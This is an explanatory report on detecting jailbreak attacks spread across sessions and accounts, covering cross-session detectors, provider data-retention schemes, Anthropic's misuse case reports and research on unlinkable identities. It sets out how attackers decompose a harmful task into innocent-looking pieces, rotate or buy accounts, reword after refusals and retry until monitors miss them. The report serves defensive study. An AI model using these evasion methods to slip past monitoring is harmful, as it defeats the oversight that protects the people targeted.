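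Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, a compression detector, was their own version of the bounded memory in CSTM-Bench and kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. CSTM-Bench's memory holds 50 messages and ranks them differently, so the comparison does not show how Magnet would perform against the original.

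| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression detector | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Both cross-session detectors caught far more attacks than the session-level one, with almost the same precision. Magnet's lead over compression is too small to matter much, at about five cases if half the scenarios were attacks.

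In a second experiment, Isak and Dressman added repeated copies of one session's messages to the histories of 100 attacks. At the two highest levels of repetition, the compression detector's detection rate fell from 59% to 44% and 43%, because the copies took up most of its 20 places. Removing near-copies before ranking would be an obvious fix. Magnet's rate fell from 73% to between 62% and 70%. Copies cannot remove a capability from an inventory, so this drop presumably came from how the language model read the sessions. The drop was larger than Magnet's lead in the main test, which suggests how much the results can vary.

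Isak and Dressman also mixed harmless sessions into the attacks. They argue in their introduction that such dilution weakens compression, but all three detectors stayed fairly stable in the experiment.

Magnet's high precision would not carry over to live traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in its test set. Half of the test cases were attacks, and the results imply a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, with one attacker for every 1,000 innocent accounts, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Some of the cases the test labelled innocent were failed attacks, which a provider looking for jailbreak attempts would want to know about.

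Magnet can also find only the attacks that experts have broken into steps in advance. The test covered two kinds of harm, and experts had planned the attacks step by step, much as they write Magnet's lists. The test therefore gives little evidence about how Magnet handles a user who reaches the same goal through steps nobody listed.

### Suspicious text, summaries or capabilities

| Record of the account | What it keeps | What it tends to lose |
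|---|---|---|
| Buffer | The 30 requests that look worst alone | Ordinary-looking pieces and the harmless requests around them |
| CSTM-Bench memory | A condensed history of 50 messages | Messages that do not stand out |
| Magnet's inventory | Which listed capabilities the agent has supplied | Refused attempts, explanations and unlisted attacks |

If the user in the invented case also had a year of ordinary programming in the account, the buffer would almost certainly keep the four password requests, but other requests would probably displace the three routines. Magnet's inventory would hold the routines and nothing from Monday. A reviewer would need both records to see that someone who wanted a password stealer now has most of its parts. Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent and capability as separate signals that a provider can combine, but they did not test combining them.

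They also object to condensed histories in general, because the messages that matter have to be chosen before anyone knows how the user will combine the pieces. A login form is unremarkable until the same user gets code for sending email, and by then the condensed history may no longer include the form. An inventory avoids this loss by keeping every listed capability, but the experts still have to decide beforehand which capabilities to list.

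Detectors that delete old records can miss slow attacks. AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, stores only the 20 riskiest groups of related queries and clears its records from time to time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that these resets may leave a limited window for slow attacks. Magnet never deletes entries from its inventory, which closes that window but creates a problem for honest users.

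### A student's coursework

Over a twelve-week term, a student taking courses in web design and computer security might ask an agent to build a login page for an assignment, write a script that emails reminders to a student society, draft a sample phishing message for a class on spotting fraud, and explain how to put a website online. Each request is legitimate, but a login page, email-sending code, a phishing message and hosting instructions could all appear on an expert's list of what a phishing attack needs.

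A session-level detector would probably flag nothing, except perhaps the sample message. The buffer would keep that message and the student's other security questions, but drop the lecture notes, essay plans and revision questions because they look harmless. The judge would then read the 30 most suspicious requests of the term without the material that shows they were coursework.

The memory in CSTM-Bench might do better, since it raised the fewest false alarms on innocent histories that resembled attacks. But those histories imitated approval chains and split instructions, so the result may not apply to a term of security coursework, which resembles an attack in a different way.

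Magnet would flag the student because it reads only the agent's side of the conversation, so it would miss an assignment brief pasted into a request. Isak and Dressman designed it this way because anyone can claim to be a student. But the design also excludes a term of exercises, lecture questions and exam revision, which would take much more effort to fake than a single claim.

The course also makes the full set of pieces much weaker evidence of misuse. Four unrelated requests would rarely come together by chance, but a syllabus can lead every student to make all four. If 200 students and one attacker all had the same inventory, only 0.5% of the flags would be correct. Students who share a laboratory account would be at even greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Sun and colleagues warn that merging unrelated people's harmless requests can make them look like one harmful plan.

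False alarms become more likely over time because capabilities are never removed from the inventory. Suppose an innocent student has a 5% chance each week of picking up each of the four capabilities, independently, and the threshold is three. The chance of a false alarm is 2% after four weeks, 25% after twelve and 88% after thirty-six. Letting old entries expire would lower those figures, but it would also help an attacker who works slowly.

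The best evidence may be whether the pieces fit together. A student's login page might be for an invented shop, the sample message might imitate a parcel company, and the email script might remind people about a chess evening. In a real phishing kit, the page copies a particular organisation's site, and the message claims to come from that organisation and links to the page. Magnet's ones and zeros are the same in both cases. A reviewer or a stronger model could tell the cases apart by reading the original outputs, if the provider still has them at the end of the term.

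## How providers store and search past sessions

Every detector that uses account history needs a record of past sessions. Without one, it cannot connect Thursday's request with Monday's, and a reviewer at the end of the term cannot check whether the student's login page and sample message fit together. The record may also hold a company's source code or a lawyer's notes on a case, and nearly all the people whose work is in it have done nothing wrong.

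A provider can intrude less on users by storing less than the full text of their conversations. A count of refused requests reveals little about a user's work, and Magnet's inventory of ones and zeros reveals only slightly more. But neither record would be enough to settle a case like the student's. During 2026, AI companies and their business customers disagreed about who should hold the original conversations.

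### Summaries of summaries

A provider that keeps everything still has far more text than people can read. Anthropic met this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a web page may come from a developer testing the page. It may also come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating false clicks. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic searches for such patterns:

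1. A language model condenses each interaction, meaning a prompt and its reply, to a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This breaks down what the user does, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
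3. Using written guidance with examples, the model assigns the usage summary to a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews it.
4. The reviewer reads the usage summary. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of others before deciding whether to warn or ban the user.

The first step, summarizing each interaction, shortens the record the most. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full record is 30 million tokens long. Summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000 tokens, which a model can read in one pass.

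A classifier that scores single exchanges reduces each one to a number. A click farm and a software tester would both produce a long run of low scores, and no rule for adding up the scores could separate them. A summary can record that every click landed on an advertisement. It can also reveal harms that nobody anticipated, because the model is instructed to flag overtly harmful use even if the guidance does not list it. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives this way.

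In the invented case, Monday's summary would record a refused request for a password stealer, and the next three would record the routines the agent wrote. The usage summary could connect the intent to the code, which neither the buffer of suspicious requests nor Magnet's inventory does alone. However, the second stage cannot recover anything the first stage dropped. If Wednesday's summary records a routine for reading a database but not which database, the usage summary will lack the most telling detail of that session.

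Anthropic's staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model the company has long since replaced, with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. At that rate, about 12 of the 300 summaries in the example would contain serious inaccuracies. Reading the originals protects users whose summaries wrongly make them look harmful, but nobody reads the originals if a faulty summary makes an attacker look harmless.

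Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries highly reliable in practice, though they published no detection rate or false-positive rate. The early traffic was also a mild test, because the worst behaviour they saw, apart from that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam.

Summaries do not remove the privacy problem either. A summary of a medical conversation is still medical information, so Anthropic restricts access to summaries just as it does to the originals. The citations are useful only while the originals exist.

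### Thirty days of history for Anthropic's strongest models

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, which left no sessions to summarise or cite. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most capable models at the time. Under the policy in *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or legal duty requires keeping them longer. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

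Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company retains data. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A stateless detector keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot detect this repetition. Anthropic argues that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

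By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can read it to investigate the alert, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. On cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, the data stays in the platform's own environment.

Thirty days is short for some of the attacks described earlier. If a user requests one piece of a four-piece task every three weeks, the store never holds more than two pieces unless a flag has preserved an older one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that period should be 30 days.

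Customers objected for other reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a business that lets a new company store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may see non-public information, privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Their own staff are cleared to handle this material, but a reviewer at Anthropic, however carefully supervised, is an outsider. According to Help Net Security, these firms already accept review but object to who does it.

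In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a company report that predicted the data retention requirement would "be unpopular" and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow, and OpenAI did not. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months after it began. From September, eligible customers could again use Fable with zero data retention while Anthropic finished a replacement. During that period, Anthropic's cross-session checks presumably had no stored text from those customers to examine.

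The 30-day rule still applies to organisations that want the strongest models but have not qualified for an exemption.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intent may become clear only when a system looks at several interactions together. Its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction alone. Private Safety Processing lets automated systems examine related interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

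The conversations can stay on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate with its own records and, if it disagrees, can send OpenAI the relevant text. The one exception, under US law, is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

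"Zero data retention" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it used to. The conversations still exist after processing, and OpenAI's software still reads them. The promise covers who holds the text or the keys to it, and which people can see it.

OpenAI has explained little about how the software reads text that the company cannot. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two relevant technologies. *Confidential computing* processes data in a part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot inspect. *Remote attestation* gives an outside party cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties with such designs. Updates are difficult because a customer who has verified one version of the safety software must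 decide whether to trust the next.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026 but appears not to have published it by early December. The Indian Express noted at the time of the preview that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a public beta on November 23, 2026. According to Metz, customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

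When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a *Safety Case*. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* says each case lists the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that a case contains no prompts or responses, so a company can load it into its ordinary security software without spreading sensitive text. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts. The customer's security team reviews them and, on Anthropic's own platform, has seven calendar days to respond.

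It is less clear how the team reads the transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the encrypted safety records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, but that the customer's staff cannot read them directly. A reviewer would need either a separate tool to open them or the company's own copy of the conversation. A company that kept no such copy might hold the records but be unable to examine them.

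Seven days is also far too long to stop an attack in progress, so Anthropic's real-time safeguards remain in place. Exame reports that on Anthropic's platform the coverage applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the standard connection between a customer's software and Claude. It does not automatically extend to data that other features store, including sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

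| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who sees the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
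| Who investigates | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer's security team |
| How a customer contests an error | The retention policy sets out no separate procedure | By choosing to send OpenAI the relevant text | By reporting the result of its review to Anthropic |

The bottom row is the least developed. Neither company has published a detailed account of what happens when it doubts a customer's explanation.

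### Campaigns that Anthropic has disrupted

Anthropic's threat reports provide the best public evidence of what an investigator can learn from a long record. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) concerns a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September of that year. The group later received the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. By September 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, criminals and lone activists were running autonomous attacks in much the same way.

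One operation in the 2026 report targeted about fifty organisations. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used a lead agent to split reconnaissance and later stages of the attack among many subagents working in parallel. They also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last had stopped.

This arrangement weakens a session-level detector in two ways. A subagent's session may contain only a small technical job, such as examining one company's servers, which resembles the security engineer's afternoon of testing. A session that starts from saved notes may contain no trace of how the operators obtained the credentials in it. A detector with access to all the sessions has an advantage, because an investigator can link the sessions through the notes the operators carry between them. Anthropic saw similar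 repetition in influence operations, where instruction files recurred almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already taken student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. Anthropic does not say which signal first exposed the operation, so the case is better evidence that session history helps in understanding a campaign than that it provides early warning.

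A case in Malaysia comes closer to a jailbreak attempt in the ordinary sense. A commercial operator used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake social media accounts. Claude refused several times, and once identified a document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. A session-level detector might have caught one of these exchanges, but the record of the operator's Claude account showed that the refusals and the later requests belonged to one project. Anthropic found the operator's account through its own detection systems.

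Some operations use many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The operator's program asked for the same batch every time: 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic has since built detectors for the operation's behaviour because it expects the operator to return with new accounts.

Monitoring missed other cases. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside research group, although the operator had been using Claude to produce daily material for a radio station. In another case, an activist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. The activist's traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. Account history is misleading in such a case because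 most of it records the legitimate owner's activity.

These reports cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and it finds accounts through both automated systems and human investigation. It did not say how much each method contributed to identifying the 832 accounts in its earlier study.

The cases also do not test the new storage arrangements. Anthropic disrupted the operations described in its 2026 report between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one involved its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a case of distillation, in which someone trained another model on Claude's answers. The 30-day rule covered only the Mythos-class models, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards did not yet exist. There may be no other cases involving Mythos-class models because their safeguards work, because attackers found the older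 models sufficient, or because Anthropic missed some attacks.

### Checking an alert without the text

Customers could investigate flagged sessions more accurately than the provider. Snowflake's reviewers could clear most of the flagged sessions because they could find out who had authorised the work. Anthropic's reviewers can read a stored conversation, but they do not have another company's staff records. When the security engineer tests her employer's application, a colleague can confirm the assignment in minutes. That colleague would also quickly recognise that nobody at the company had sent the requests made with a stolen key.

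If the provider has only a category and a severity, it is much harder to tell the engineer's test from a real intrusion, because both could produce a severe alert for offensive cyber activity. If alerts were as imprecise as those in Snowflake's review, where at most 8% were real, a provider that punished every flagged customer would be wrong at least 92% of the time. If it waits for the customer's explanation instead, it depends on the customer having enough staff to investigate and reporting the result honestly. Help Net Security observes that customers become responsible for staffing the alert queue.

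The customer's honesty matters most when the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. The September report includes an advertising agency in France that used Claude to write for about 70 fabricated news sites. Under a customer-review arrangement, an alert about such a firm would go to the people running the operation. Limiting the arrangement to eligible organisations reduces this risk, but a manager at a well-established company can also direct misuse.

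Providers also lose evidence that could improve their detectors. Anthropic's investigators understood the Bangladeshi operation because they could read the program's fixed requests and the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake". They would have learned neither from a harm category and a list of transcript identifiers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not use conversations under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train its models or classifiers. This protects customers' secrets, but Anthropic then depends on reports from customers' security teams to learn why an alert was wrong.

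Separate storage also makes it harder to detect campaigns that span several companies. Anthropic argues that effective detection has to correlate activity across accounts as well as over time. An attacker using keys stolen from five companies would leave part of the campaign in each company's cloud. Each security team could read its own part, but Anthropic would have five alerts and no text to help connect them.

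## When requests cannot be tied to one person

Even if all five companies whose keys were stolen gave their logs to the provider, the provider would still need to know which requests came from the same person. Detectors that use a single account's history assume this *linkage* is already known.

Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account or share a payment card. An *access coalition* is the person or team that collects the answers in one place. If the user in the invented case had asked for the three routines through three unrelated accounts, the provider would see three linkable groups, but one access coalition would have all the code. When students share a laboratory account, one linkable group contains many access coalitions.

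Resale services make it harder to group requests by person. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service with 881 users that kept a pool of Claude accounts and sent each request through one of them, without showing the customer which. An account in such a pool can carry requests from many unrelated customers, and one customer's requests may be spread over several accounts.

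### Two situations with the same record

Sun and colleagues ask whether a provider can stop decomposition when the attacker uses identities that it cannot connect. Their argument has three premises:

- Each request is permissible by itself, so a stateless detector has no reason to refuse it.
- Innocent users ask for the same things.
- The attacker combines the answers out of the provider's sight, for example on a laptop.

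Suppose three accounts with no visible connection each ask a coding agent for one of the three routines. The requests could come from three programmers at different firms, or from one person collecting the parts of a password stealer. The wording, accounts, times and order are identical in both cases, so any detector working from this record must treat them alike. Allowing all three requests would let the attack succeed, while refusing one would stop the attack but turn away an honest programmer if the requests came from three people.

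A better judge would not solve this problem. Embeddings, summaries, classifier scores and the guarded model's internal activity all derive from the same requests, so they are the same in both versions. Sun and colleagues prove that no signal computed from the requests alone can reveal who combines the answers. The provider needs outside evidence, such as proof of identity or a record of what someone later did with the code.

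The argument so far rules out certainty, but a provider could still guess well if one version were much more likely than the other. To quantify the problem, Sun and colleagues add a stronger assumption, *role exchangeability*. Under this assumption, the attacker's request for each piece of a task is mixed with innocent requests for the same piece, and nothing the provider can see makes any one of them more likely to be the attacker's.

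### How many innocent requests a defence must refuse

When requests cannot be tied to one person, a provider can stop attackers only by refusing innocent users at the same rate. If one attacker and ten innocent users ask for the same piece of a task, refusing it to everyone blocks ten innocent requests. The attacker needs every piece, so the provider can stop the task by refusing just one. Choosing the piece that the fewest innocent users want blocks the fewest innocent requests.

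Let D be the number of innocent requests the provider would have to refuse to stop every task this way, and B the number it refuses on average. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, no defence can do better than

lowest attack success = 1 − B/D

until B reaches D, when attack success is zero. Attack success here means the success rate on whichever task the defence protects least. The best possible defence is crude: with probability B/D, it refuses the cheapest piece of every task to everyone, and otherwise it refuses nothing.

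Sun and colleagues work through a balanced case with 91 tasks, 365 pieces and one innocent request for each piece. Stopping every task means refusing one innocent request per task, so D is 91, or about 25% of the 365 innocent requests. If the provider will refuse only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attacks still succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91).

Retries make the figure worse. If attackers and innocent users can both try up to R times, the formula becomes

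lowest attack success = 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

β is the share of innocent requests that the provider refuses, counting retries, and d is the cost of full protection expressed as a share, which is 91/365 in the balanced case. With β at 1% and five attempts, the attack success rate rises from 96% to about 99%.

That rise depends on how the provider counts its mistakes. The provider has to refuse all five attempts to deny someone a piece permanently, so one persistent innocent user accounts for five refusals. If the provider instead limits the share of innocent users who never get an answer to 1%, the result stays at 96% however many retries it allows.

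This second result holds for an ideal defender that recognises and refuses every rewording. Real detectors are less consistent, so retries help attackers more. Suppose a task has four pieces and each attempt at a piece has an independent 50% chance of getting through. The attacker collects all four pieces 6% of the time with one attempt at each, and 88% of the time with five attempts at each.

The 1% and 25% are shares of the innocent requests that match a piece of an attack, and such requests may be a tiny part of all traffic. If one innocent request in 1,000 matched, refusing a quarter of the matches would affect only 0.025% of innocent traffic. A provider might accept that to prevent the gravest harms. But the refusals would fall on a small group, such as security engineers, and might block much of their work.

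### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the argument with synthetic programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright, a local model without refusals could not complete it alone, the protected model answered each piece separately, and the combined answers worked. Of 491 tasks, 262 passed. The main set contains the 91 tasks whose pieces each had at least ten matched innocent requests, 11,393 in total.

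Language models wrote the innocent versions, and each version had to produce code that passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. The researchers then rotated which matched request belonged to the attacker, so no policy could succeed by recognising the attacker's wording.

The ten policies ranged from no defence to a ledger with perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. To be adequate, a policy had to reduce attacks while refusing at most 1% of matched innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the 21 tasks reserved for the main evaluation, with one attempt at each piece, some of the results were:

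| Policy | Attack success | Matched innocent requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Ledger with perfect knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% |
| Reference: perfect knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

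None of the ten policies was adequate. The best realistic policy within both limits, the judge with a running summary, stopped only about one attack in 40. Comparing the perfect ledger with the bottom row, a reference point that no provider could run, shows the value of linkage. The perfect ledger knew exactly what each request supplied but still refused 22% of the matched innocent requests, while the policy in the bottom row knew who would combine the answers and refused none of them. When the perfect ledger kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with fresh identities always succeeded.

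The policies also transferred badly to 11 task families left out of tuning. The policies that stayed within both limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt, and one retry raised that to 100% when matched innocent requests were plentiful. The judge with a running summary cut attack success to 2.5% on these tasks, but it also refused 65% of the matched innocent requests. In a separate test, an attacker that learned only from whether its requests got through reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that did not adapt.

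The results for the language-model judges are weak evidence of what a well-equipped provider could achieve. All four judges used a model with only 2 billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of a request. The matched innocent requests had a median length of more than 6,000 characters and opened with background material, so the judges almost never reached the question. Sun and colleagues dropped a planned test with a larger judge because of its cost.

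The perfect ledger is stronger evidence, because its record of the pieces is already complete and better reading of the requests could not improve it. But rotating the attacker's role makes the roles exchangeable by design. The experiment confirms what follows from that assumption, but it does not measure how often real attackers are indistinguishable from real customers.

### Established customers and rare pieces

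Role exchangeability fails if innocent requests come from customers the provider can recognise. If the same web firms ask for upload routines every month, for example, the provider can keep serving them and refuse those routines to newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' most favourable arrangement, a rule of this kind stopped every one-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matched innocent requests. When every innocent request came from a new, unconnected user, stopping every such attack required refusing 17.5% of the innocent requests.

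Real customers probably fall between these extremes. The researchers generated random groupings of the innocent requests and limited refusals to 1%. The median attack success rate was 80%, and in nine out of ten groupings it was between 36% and 91%. Sixteen attempts raised the median to 99%, again counting every repeated refusal against the limit. Recognising customers therefore helps, but how much it helps depends on facts about the customer base that outside researchers cannot see.

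A rule against newcomers also treats new start-ups and students as suspect, and it does not stop an attacker who uses a key stolen from an established customer.

How far the second premise holds, that innocent users ask for the same pieces, also depends on the task. If no innocent user wants one of the pieces, the provider can stop the whole task by refusing that piece, without turning away anyone innocent. If only a few innocent users want it, the provider still turns away fewer of them than it would for a common request. When Sun and colleagues cut the matched innocent requests to one for each attack request in the unfamiliar task families, the judge with a running summary held attackers' success to 40% with one attempt, although five attempts raised it to 84%. The password stealer in the invented case is hard to stop because programmers ask for all three routines every day, whereas a task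 that needs one unusual laboratory technique would be easier to stop.

### Recovering linkage from behaviour

Requests from different accounts may still resemble one another because the same person or program wrote them. Brown and colleagues built a cross-account monitor in 2026 to detect this resemblance. It gives each new request a suspicion score, converts the request and its context into an embedding, and places it in a cluster of similar activity from all users. Once a cluster holds enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

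In a test with 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor, which pooled evidence across conversations, caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the innocent conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows, and a large provider has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each attack.

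This result is less discouraging than Sun and colleagues' partly because the innocent traffic was different. Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, so a cluster of suspicious requests would contain few innocent look-alikes. That is closer to an attack whose parts are unusual. Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack request with innocent requests for the same part, which is closer to an attack built from everyday parts.

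Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link sessions directly. They imagined an organisation that runs several independent agents behind one proxy, a gateway that logs prompts, tool calls and timing. The attacks were prompt injections, so the campaigns came from third parties, but linking an attacker's sessions poses much the same problem. Their method compares two sessions at a time:

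similarity = 0.6 × tool-use similarity + 0.4 × writing-style similarity

Tool-use similarity compares short sequences of tool calls, whether each call succeeded, and what the agent tried after a failure. Writing-style similarity compares short runs of characters and bytes, which reflect habits of punctuation and phrasing. Park and colleagues also measured timing, but gave it no weight because it did not help when they tuned the formula.

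The main test used 2,000 synthetic sessions, 70% of them innocent. The method reached an AUROC of 0.82 at identifying whether two sessions came from the same campaign. Adapted detectors and language-model judges scored 0.50 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, but both were weak baselines. The detectors linked sessions with similar suspicion scores, and two unrelated attacks can be equally suspicious. The judges processed sessions in batches of 50, so many pairs never appeared in the same batch.

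Some of the method's success came from the writing styles assigned to the simulated attackers. In a harder test, Park and colleagues gave each attacker two styles and shared each style among many attackers. They then checked whether the method could match one attacker's differently written sessions:

| Evidence used | AUROC in the main test | AUROC with styles crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and style | 0.82 | 0.60 |
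| Tool use alone | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Style alone | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Writing style alone did worse than guessing because it linked different attackers who wrote alike. Tool use worked better, and the combined method scored 0.66 to 0.71 on controlled runs of real agent software. This suggests that attackers leave some traces beyond their wording, but not enough to identify a campaign reliably.

Comparing sessions in pairs can produce many false links even when the error rate is low. Two thousand sessions form about 2 million pairs, so wrongly linking 1% of them would produce about 20,000 false links. Park and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank cases for human review, never to block anyone automatically.

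Park and colleagues also warn that style fingerprints can encode the writing habits of a person or team. Someone misusing the method could help connect an employee's named account with an anonymous one. They recommend restricting access to the fingerprints, keeping them only as long as necessary, and not comparing different organisations' data without explicit rules.

Providers have managed to link requests sent from different accounts, at least for very large campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that the company traced to three Chinese AI laboratories, which were using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic linked the activity using IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

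These were not jailbreak attempts, and their volume helped reveal them. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 each. By contrast, a task split into four pieces across four accounts might leave only four requests to compare.

### What an identity check proves

A provider could tie requests to one person again by allowing each person only one account. Account-level detectors would then have all of a lone attacker's requests in one history, but several people working together could still split a task across their accounts.

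Ordinary sign-up rules fall far short of tying requests to one person. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new user needs no phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. The company asks for one when a customer creates a first API key, but one number can serve three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

Full identity checks are stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. But OpenAI requires verification only for some products and features, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases". An attacker can still spread requests across accounts where no identity check is required.

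Even a successful identity check proves only who opened the account. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people who opened and verified accounts for unknown buyers in November 2026. One woman earned about $1 and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited others said she and the recruit shared about $3 for each completed job.

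In Sun and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tasks, an attack that used a new identity for every request needed an average of 3.45 identities when there was no defence. It needed 5.42 against the policy that refused the most, with up to five attempts at each piece. At $3 each, these identities would cost about $10 to $16, plus any subscriptions. To deter attackers through the cost of new accounts, a provider would have to make accounts far more expensive, which would also deter ordinary customers.

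Some offers to new customers make opening accounts profitable. The service that The Hacker News describes advertised that it could sell cheap access because it used free credits given to new cloud customers. Ending these credits for unverified accounts would raise the cost of new identities without requiring anything from existing customers. Purchased accounts can also leave evidence. According to Cheng, the brokers supplied the email address and payment card, and shared payment details were among the clues Anthropic used against the distillation campaigns.

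### Identity as a condition of access

An identity check may be more useful for controlling access to a particular capability than for finding every account a person owns. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme for verified security workers. OpenAI says that with GPT-5.5, approved members face fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities or analyse malware, but safeguards still block requests such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

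Such a programme lets a provider refuse everyone else while blocking fewer innocent requests. Suppose that nine in ten innocent requests for the pieces a provider wants to restrict come from verified customers, and that no attacker can get verified. In the balanced case with 91 tasks, refusing those pieces to all unverified users would stop every attack and block about 2.5% of matched innocent requests, instead of 25%. This benefit depends on keeping attackers out, so a trade in verified accounts would quickly undermine it.

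Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since September 1, 2026, individual members have had to sign in with a key stored on a physical device or return to standard access. This makes an account harder to steal or share, but a verified member can still pass the model's answers to someone else.

OpenAI also warns of limits on its more permissive security models when customers use zero data retention or reach the models through another company's platform. In those cases, OpenAI may know less about who is making a request and why. Verifying the customer does not identify every person who sends requests through that customer's service.

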